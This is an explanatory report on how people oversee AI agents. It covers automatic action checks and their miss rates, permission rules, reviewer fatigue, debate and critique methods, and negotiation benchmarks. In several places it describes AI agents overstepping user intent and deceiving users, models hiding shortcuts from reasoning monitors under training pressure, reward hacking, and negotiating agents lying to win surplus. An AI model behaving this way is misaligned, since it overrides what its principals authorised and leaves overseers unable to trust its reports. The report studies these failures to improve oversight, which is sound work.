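Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the user's project without going through Anthropic's automatic check. The user can review these edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. A separate model reviews most of the riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

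This model treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. The same rule might have stopped the gym-booking agent if Andrew had only asked whether it could move him up the waitlist.

Consent is also where the check most often fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

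Making the check stricter would bring back interruptions. A quick first pass missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second look at the blocked actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Over 200 harmless actions, the second look would reduce false alarms from 17 to about one.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The company had said the earlier version was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

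### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also set rules once and let the software apply them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people's own rules protect them better than the alternatives.

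In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

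The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the oversteps, compared with 60% for the group that approved every action and 54% for the group with automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action. The difference between the rule writers and the automatic-review group was less certain.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the oversteps. Only 15 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, though writing them took up much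 of the time saved. Participants in all three groups felt very much in control.

Yan counted an action as an overstep if the assigned tasks did not call for it, even if the participant was glad to have it done. All 31 rule writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. They were extending the assistant's authority, so it is hard to see this as a failure of protection. But people also approved 24 of 56 oversteps that they had said beforehand the assistant should never make, which suggests the prompts sometimes led them to abandon their own limits.

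The simulation had no real stakes. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the original participants showed a similar gap.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Anthropic responds to reviewer fatigue by having software do more of the reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues instead that the design of agents is wearing people down, a problem it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer", and that developers should change that design.

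Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also following the agent's plan, judging each step and foreseeing its effects, often faster than they can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped agents' displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

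Training could make this worse. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not document it in a deployed agent.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) explain why a pause button or an approval prompt is not enough. A person also needs to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and have some control over what it does. Builders often neglect the first two because a prompt is easier to make than a usable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. Users who can't follow such a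 record risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

Samir Passi co-wrote both papers and the study of 17 developers, so the three are not independent evidence. Anthropic's own trial supports the claim that people become less vigilant within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker and comes mostly from self-reports and from other kinds of AI and automation.

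Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to keep up. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it gives one.

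Automatic checks remove many routine approval prompts, but they don't settle this disagreement. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Much as in the situation Bainbridge described, the user then has to judge the actions the check blocked, perhaps after an hour of paying no attention.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include grouping related actions into one review, asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, and enforcing breaks. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They do not test the remedies, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

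### Undo, stop and the choice of controls

When an action can be fully reversed, an undo option lets the user judge it by its result. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour reversible steps, such as writing a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. For such actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, then a chance to undo.

People can undo a mistake only if someone notices it. The research organisation METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies 25 of them as involving both overreach and deception. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so a user or an automatic monitor with access to those logs could have found out what happened.

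A stop control should work even if the model ignores it, for example by having the harness end the run or cut off the agent's access. Someone must also be watching to use it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator addressed this by working on sensitive sites, such as email, only under the user's active supervision. It also asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks.

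Someone selling a car could use several of these controls together. The agent can search listings and draft replies without asking, because the owner can easily discard a bad draft. The owner can approve the bargaining plan before the agent contacts any buyer. The harness can block every outgoing message that mentions a price below $5,000, and this limit will hold even if the model loses the original instruction. It will also block a harmless message turning down $4,800, but then the owner only has to answer one extra question. An automatic check can look for problems a simple rule would miss, such as a false claim about the clutch. The owner then has to approve only the sale itself, with the price, the buyer and the agreed minimum on the screen, without first clicking through 50 routine prompts.

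## Helping people judge work they cannot easily check

A car owner can easily see whether an agent's advertisement mentions the mileage, but would find it much harder to judge the agent's ten-page report concluding that a $900 clutch repair would add $1,500 to the sale price. The owner would need to know what clutches cost, how buyers react to a recent repair and whether the agent chose its comparison sales fairly. An owner who can't check any of this may approve the report just because it reads well.

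Training on such approvals teaches a model little about quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is 1.10 if judges pick the better one 75% of the time, but zero if they pick it half the time. The choices then contain no information about quality, so the reward depends on length, confidence or anything else that sways the judges. If judges pick the better answer less than half the time, training favours the worse one. That can happen when wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, and models have learned to write such answers under ordinary RLHF.

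Adding judges helps only if each is right more often than wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right just 35% of the time. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore try to improve the individual judgments.

### Splitting the work into parts

One approach is to divide the work into pieces that a person can check. A person or a model lists the claims the conclusion depends on. A checker compares each claim with the evidence, splits any claim that is still too hard to check, and combines the results into an overall verdict. The clutch report depends on the price of the repair and on what repaired and unrepaired cars sold for. The owner can ring a garage to check the repair price without understanding the sales figures.

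*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that breaks a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence and selects quotations. It then explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and rates the claims and the sentence. Its verdicts matched those of high-quality human raters on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The team did not test a version that skipped splitting sentences into claims, so we can't tell from this figure how much that step contributed.

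Small chances of error add up when a conclusion depends on many parts. If a report depends on 20 claims and each check has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 checks are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Checking the parts can also miss an omission. Every sale price in the clutch report could be accurate even if the agent had left out three sales that contradicted its conclusion.

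### Having a model write critiques

A second model, the critic, can read the first model's answer and point to specific problems. The person checks those problems before judging the answer. This helps if confirming a problem is easier than finding it. For example, an owner who would never have wondered whether $900 included labour can settle the question quickly once the critic raises it.

OpenAI's best-known work of this kind is CriticGPT, from 2024. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more real faults also tends to invent more, so someone who can't tell real faults from invented ones may reject good work.

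Critiques can also help when the judge is a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) added a critique turn to reinforcement learning from AI feedback and found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. The paper contrasts this result with earlier research in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse. Neither result shows whether a human judge would benefit.

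### Having two models argue

A critic may be wrong, so debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the other side respond. Two equally capable models receive opposing answers to a question and argue for them over a fixed number of rounds, each reading what the other has written. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and developers can use that choice as a reward. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so honest arguments tend to win.

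Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with non-experts. The questions covered 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the topic.

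Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another group, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is statistically significant but looks larger than it is, because the group started below chance and would have risen to 50% by guessing at random. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time also produces a reward gap of only about 0.31.

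Combining participants' judgments in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't raise accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups talked about a debate they had read and 62.2% afterward. Judgments that participants rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model therefore can't assume that debate will still help.

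The single adviser is a weak comparison, because a real assistant isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) let people question a model that gave its own answer rather than an assigned one. Across two studies, the extra assistance the researchers designed gave human judges no overall advantage over this simple conversation. In July 2025, the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten it. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't show whether one can, because its adviser also argued for assigned answers.

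Debate has worked best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, it beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An agent that has spent hours on a report knows things its user doesn't, so this advantage may be common. But debate may become less effective as the systems being overseen become stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

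### Sending each case to the better judge

In the methods above, a person judges every case. It may be better to let a model decide the cases it judges well and give people the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this with their fact-checking model. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. If confidence was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several people.

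The people were 475 paid online workers without special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and by majority vote 80.6%, both below the model's 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The benefit of sending these sentences to people is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

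which is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. People improved the result even though they were worse judges overall, because the model's confidence was a good guide to where it would fail. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones, although other thresholds also beat the model alone.

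### What kind of help people can use

The team then gave people the model's help on the difficult sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the model's work or none of it. Showing only search results and quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, helped most. It raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from below 70% without help to 73.3%.

To see why, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the model had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. When the model was right, people who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. Over-reliance means that people do worse with help than without it when the model is wrong. In those cases, people who saw the evidence were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

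Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unaided group when it was wrong. The model was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so a gain of 15 points where it was right would be canceled by a loss of about 23 points on the rest. The team also tried a one-round debate, with two full explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the model was right, perhaps because people ignored both explanations.

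With evidence and majority voting, people were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, bringing the combined system to 91.3%. The earlier 89.3% came from workers who rated their sentences without help in a previous round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a later round, the more experienced workers brought the combined system to 90.3% without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference to them, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

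Giving reviewers evidence may also help in professional settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Across 204 paired reviews, an assistant that supplied citations raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Reviewers' confidence rose modestly, roughly in line with their accuracy.

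How often experts follow a recommendation is a poor measure of over-reliance, because following good advice is sensible. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research in which an algorithm was better than judges at identifying high-risk defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' own decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, possibly because judges gave too much weight to striking details. In another study it covers, a risk-assessment tool was wrong more often than judges working alone, and recommended cash bail too readily. The same rate of agreement could therefore reflect good judgment with the first algorithm and over-reliance with the second. To tell which, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong, and for a bail decision that may take years to find out or may never be known.

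### Reading an agent's action record

An agent that operates a web browser leaves a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can find mistakes in such records. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used a browser agent called Magentic-UI.

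In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed the record showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the basket contained only two.

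The second study compared three summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, and each summary came with different tasks, so the percentages are only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can still carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that.

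For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with this display and half with the original one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
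| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. Participants also found errors about 40 seconds faster, but both differences are uncertain with so few people. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original record, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have led them to check again. With the checklist, they were about equally sure in both cases.

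The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to people's false confidence. Researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants did value the list of assumptions, which could show the car's owner that the agent had assumed an average garage price. Marking which requirements someone had checked independently might reduce false confidence, but the study didn't test this.

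Better displays also don't guarantee that people can fix the problems they find. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. An agent might write that it couldn't find a repair price and would make one up, and its finished report would not show this. But a model can also take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, and training can make this more common.

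In October 2026, for example, Google reported analysing a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of applying training pressure to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

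If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

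Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is strong evidence that something is wrong, but reasoning that doesn't is weaker evidence that the work is sound. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks and never mentions one when it hasn't taken any. At the rate of silence at the start of Google's run, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would have a 2.7% chance of containing one. At the final rate, the chance would be 8.3%. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anyone who reads an agent's reasoning therefore also needs to compare it with the agent's actions and with evidence the agent didn't write, such as a quote directly from the garage.

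## Testing how well AI agents negotiate for someone

The result of a negotiation, such as a contract price, is usually easy to check, but it doesn't show by itself whether an agent did well. That depends on what the other side would have accepted, which the person the agent acts for rarely finds out. Researchers can build tests in which they know this because they set both sides' limits themselves.

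### Reservation price, outside option and surplus

Suppose a dealer has offered a car owner $8,000 and will keep the offer open. This is the owner's outside option, meaning what they can get if talks with a private buyer fail. It sets the owner's reservation price, the worst price at which they still prefer a deal to no deal, at $8,000. The private buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for $10,000, so that is the buyer's reservation price. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $2,000 gap is the surplus they have to divide:

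seller's share = (price − seller's reservation price) / (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

Suppose a seller can get $8,000 from a dealer and a buyer will pay up to $10,000, which leaves a surplus of $2,000 to divide. An agent that always sells at $8,100 wins the seller 5% of that surplus. An agent that sells at $9,600 wins 80%, but if it closes only 70% of its negotiations, it averages 56%. If the seller goes to the dealer whenever talks fail, the second agent brings in $9,120 on average, compared with $8,100 for the first. A test that measured only how often agents close a deal would wrongly rank the first agent higher, at 100% to 70%.

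How the two agents compare depends on the owner's outside option. If the dealer withdrew and the next best offer was $4,600, they would do equally well on average. If the dealer's offer stood but the buyer would pay at most $7,500, no price would suit both sides, so the right result would be no deal. An agent that always closes a deal would then cost the owner at least $500.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's limit, no voluntary system of trading can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A deal rate below 100% may therefore result from agents holding out for good terms.

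### Scores that depend on the opponent

How good a negotiated price is depends on the opponent. For a seller, $9,600 may be an excellent result against a stubborn buyer but a poor one against a buyer in a hurry. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, measured how much the opponent matters. They had five models, most of them from 2025, negotiate with each other and with copies of themselves, as both buyer and seller. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. For 200 of the products, no price suited both sides.

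OpenAI's o3 won 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 67.7% when selling to a copy of itself. o3 ranked first as both buyer and seller, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second in both roles. The order of the other three models depended on the role. DeepSeek-V3, for example, ranked third as a buyer and last as a seller. Testing a model in only one role, or against only one opponent, could therefore give it a misleading rank.

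o3 held out for more and still closed 95.6% of the possible deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the other models, then made larger concessions than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it won the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals (86.4%). All the models had instructions that recommended aggressive opening offers, so these results don't show how they would bargain without that advice.

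Some of o3's success came from deals that left its opponents worse off than no deal. When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, sellers accepted a price below their own limit 5.0% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. A minimum price enforced by the harness would prevent these losses but would still allow a sale at $8,100.

### Several issues at once

A sale can involve terms other than price. Suppose getting the car by Friday is worth an extra $600 to the buyer and would cost the owner $100 in taxi fares. Agreeing to the early handover raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,500. At $9,000 with a later handover, each side gains $1,000. At $9,300 with an early one, the owner gains $1,200 and the buyer $1,300. The owner is $200 better off, but a test that reports only shares would score this as a worse result, because the owner's share of the surplus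 fell from 50% to 48%.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the total surplus separately from how the two sides split it. The researchers adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses, including a job offer, a property sale and a licensing deal. Each side has private instructions that fix how much every possible agreement is worth to it, and the two exchange messages for up to six rounds. The researchers narrowed 326 models to 13, partly by testing whether they would walk away when no deal was possible.

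The researchers had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself to measure how well it found mutually useful trades. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students reached 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. GPT-5 reached 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. A harness that made models track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, but barely changed GPT-5's result. With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. Testing a model without a harness can therefore underestimate how well an agent that a company builds around it would negotiate.

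For competition between different models, Zhu and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models use to predict people's choices, so that it predicts a share of the surplus:

expected share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill gap + first-speaker effect + role effect)))

If neither speaking first nor the role matters, the stronger model gets 62% of the surplus when the skill gap is 0.5. Fitting all the results together corrects for the advantages of a role or of speaking first, and the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking. But the formula gives each model a single skill number, so it can't represent a model that does well against one kind of opponent and badly against another.

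### Models against trained people

Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5 at the end of their course. In the property sale, which was only about price, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus across 68 sessions. The students were always the sellers, so part of this lead may come from the role. In a hiring exercise with several issues, roles were assigned at random and the students had just had a lesson on that kind of bargaining. The students won 53.8% of the surplus across 40 sessions, but the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

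These results are useful because models may respond to one another in ways that people wouldn't. Still, the students knew they were doing a class exercise, and their money was not at stake beyond a lottery. A couple who need to sell a car before they move may be less patient and care more about being treated fairly.

### What a price leaves out

An owner may prefer $9,000 from a neighbour who stays friendly to $9,600 from one who feels cheated. PieArena tries to measure some of this by having AI judges look for lies and rate how each negotiator's conduct would affect its reputation. The judges didn't know which model they were judging, and the researchers checked their judgments against those of other AI judges and people.

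The lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models usually lied more when only the price was at issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in exercises with several issues to 50.4% in a price negotiation, and the smaller o4-mini's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer or an urgent deadline.

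Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win more of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates. The same increase in the reputation gap went with 1.8 points less. These correlations don't prove cause and effect, but they suggest that a leaderboard based on surplus alone will tend to favour conduct that some principals would reject. GPT-5.2 had one of the highest lie rates but also one of the two best reputation scores, so a pleasant manner may have raised its reputation despite its lying.

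PieArena tells each agent exactly what every outcome is worth to its side. This makes scoring possible, but it also means the agent doesn't have to find out what the person it represents wants. An agent could score very well and still promise a buyer a car on Friday because the owner never mentioned needing it until Sunday. High scores show that an agent can pursue a stated goal against an opponent, which is only part of representing someone well.

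### An opponent the evaluator can see through

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which a program plays the opponent. The program has a reservation price, a level of urgency and an attitude that the researchers know but the agent doesn't. The program decides when to accept, when to walk away and what to offer. A language model then puts each decision into words but can't change it.

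For a seller, the program's next price follows a simple pattern:

next price = last price − concession rate × (last price − reservation price) + random variation

A seller with a reservation price of $8,000 and a concession rate of 20% that last asked for $9,500 would next ask for about $9,200. The rate depends on the seller's urgency and attitude, and on how the agent has bargained so far. Because every agent faces the same programs with the same random draws, differences in results come from the agents.

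Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, no deal was possible, and the agents almost never agreed to one. The table gives some of the models' results in the other two-thirds, along with those of a simple program that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
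| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the car example. Doubao closed the most deals of any model but came second to last on surplus. In a version with 192 business scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592, and the best simple program made $48,776.

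Because Zhang and colleagues know the opponent's program, they can also look for the causes of a poor result. Some versions of the opponent wrote messages that gave honest clues to its attitude, and others wrote neutral ones. Every model won 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when it had the clues. Friendly messages seemed to make agents concede too much. Training on human approval can produce a similar tendency to agree, although the researchers didn't test what caused the concessions.

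In another experiment, the researchers gave agents the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal strategy that the researchers had calculated. When they told the model the hidden facts outright, it did better than that strategy. The model's difficulty in using probabilities matters because they are usually all an agent has in a real sale.

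The test's obvious weakness is that the opponent is a program that behaves as its designers thought a negotiator should. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories from Amazon, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. But the same program played the other side, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold against people. The test also covers only negotiations over a single price.

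### Comparison with game theory

Game theory offers another standard, since economists have worked out what perfectly rational players would do in some simple negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used one in which a shop buys stock from a supplier. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. In the theoretical solution, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its strategy, and each updates its beliefs sensibly from the other's offers.

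Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations with one another. In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, they agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9², or 81%, of its first-round value. At the various discount rates Liang and Xu used, the agents kept only 66.2% of the surplus. Agents can exchange offers in seconds, though, so the extra rounds matter mainly when each one has to wait for something slower, such as a manager's approval.

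The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Agents in TERMS-Bench almost never made this mistake, perhaps because they only had to compare a price with a limit. The models here had to work out how much stock a shop would sell. PieArena found a similar divide in arithmetic, where GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its deals correctly 5.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 always did. A company could catch such errors with a small program that calculates the profit before anyone signs.

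Stronger models created more surplus, but they didn't always get more of it. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to the other companies' strongest models, it kept only 27%. Someone choosing an agent to sell a car would therefore need to know how well it negotiates as a seller, which a general capability score doesn't measure.

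Instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt gave numbers for how much each side would lose from delay, and these accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A principal can tell an agent to act as if delay matters little, even when the principal is in a hurry. Restricting the agents to numerical offers also raised GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer from 41.9% to 51.3%. A ranking of models therefore partly reflects how they respond to one set of instructions.

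### When the test is at fault

Errors in the testing software can also change the results. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated an influential 2024 test in which six agents negotiate over a construction project. The agents must settle five issues, such as the height of a tower. A deal succeeds if it gives at least five of the six parties their minimum score, including the two with a veto.

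The original test reported how often agents leaked their private scores. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the software caused most of the leaks in their own runs. If a model left out the markers around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone. This penalised weaker models for formatting errors and made those errors look like bad bargaining. The scoring program also lowered one party's minimum by 10 points. When that party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program counted its last valid one, which inflated the results.

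The team fixed these faults but still couldn't get a clear ranking, because models did better in some games than in others. All five games were about construction, so the test gave little evidence about other subjects. The replication confirmed that agents told to be greedy or to sabotage a deal made the group's results worse. It also added measures of fairness, such as the score of the worst-off party, since the total score can be high even when five parties do well by ignoring the sixth.

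### Training on negotiation rewards

A test that can score a deal automatically can also supply a reward for training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a copy of the original model. The reward for a deal was the buyer's share of the surplus:

reward = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

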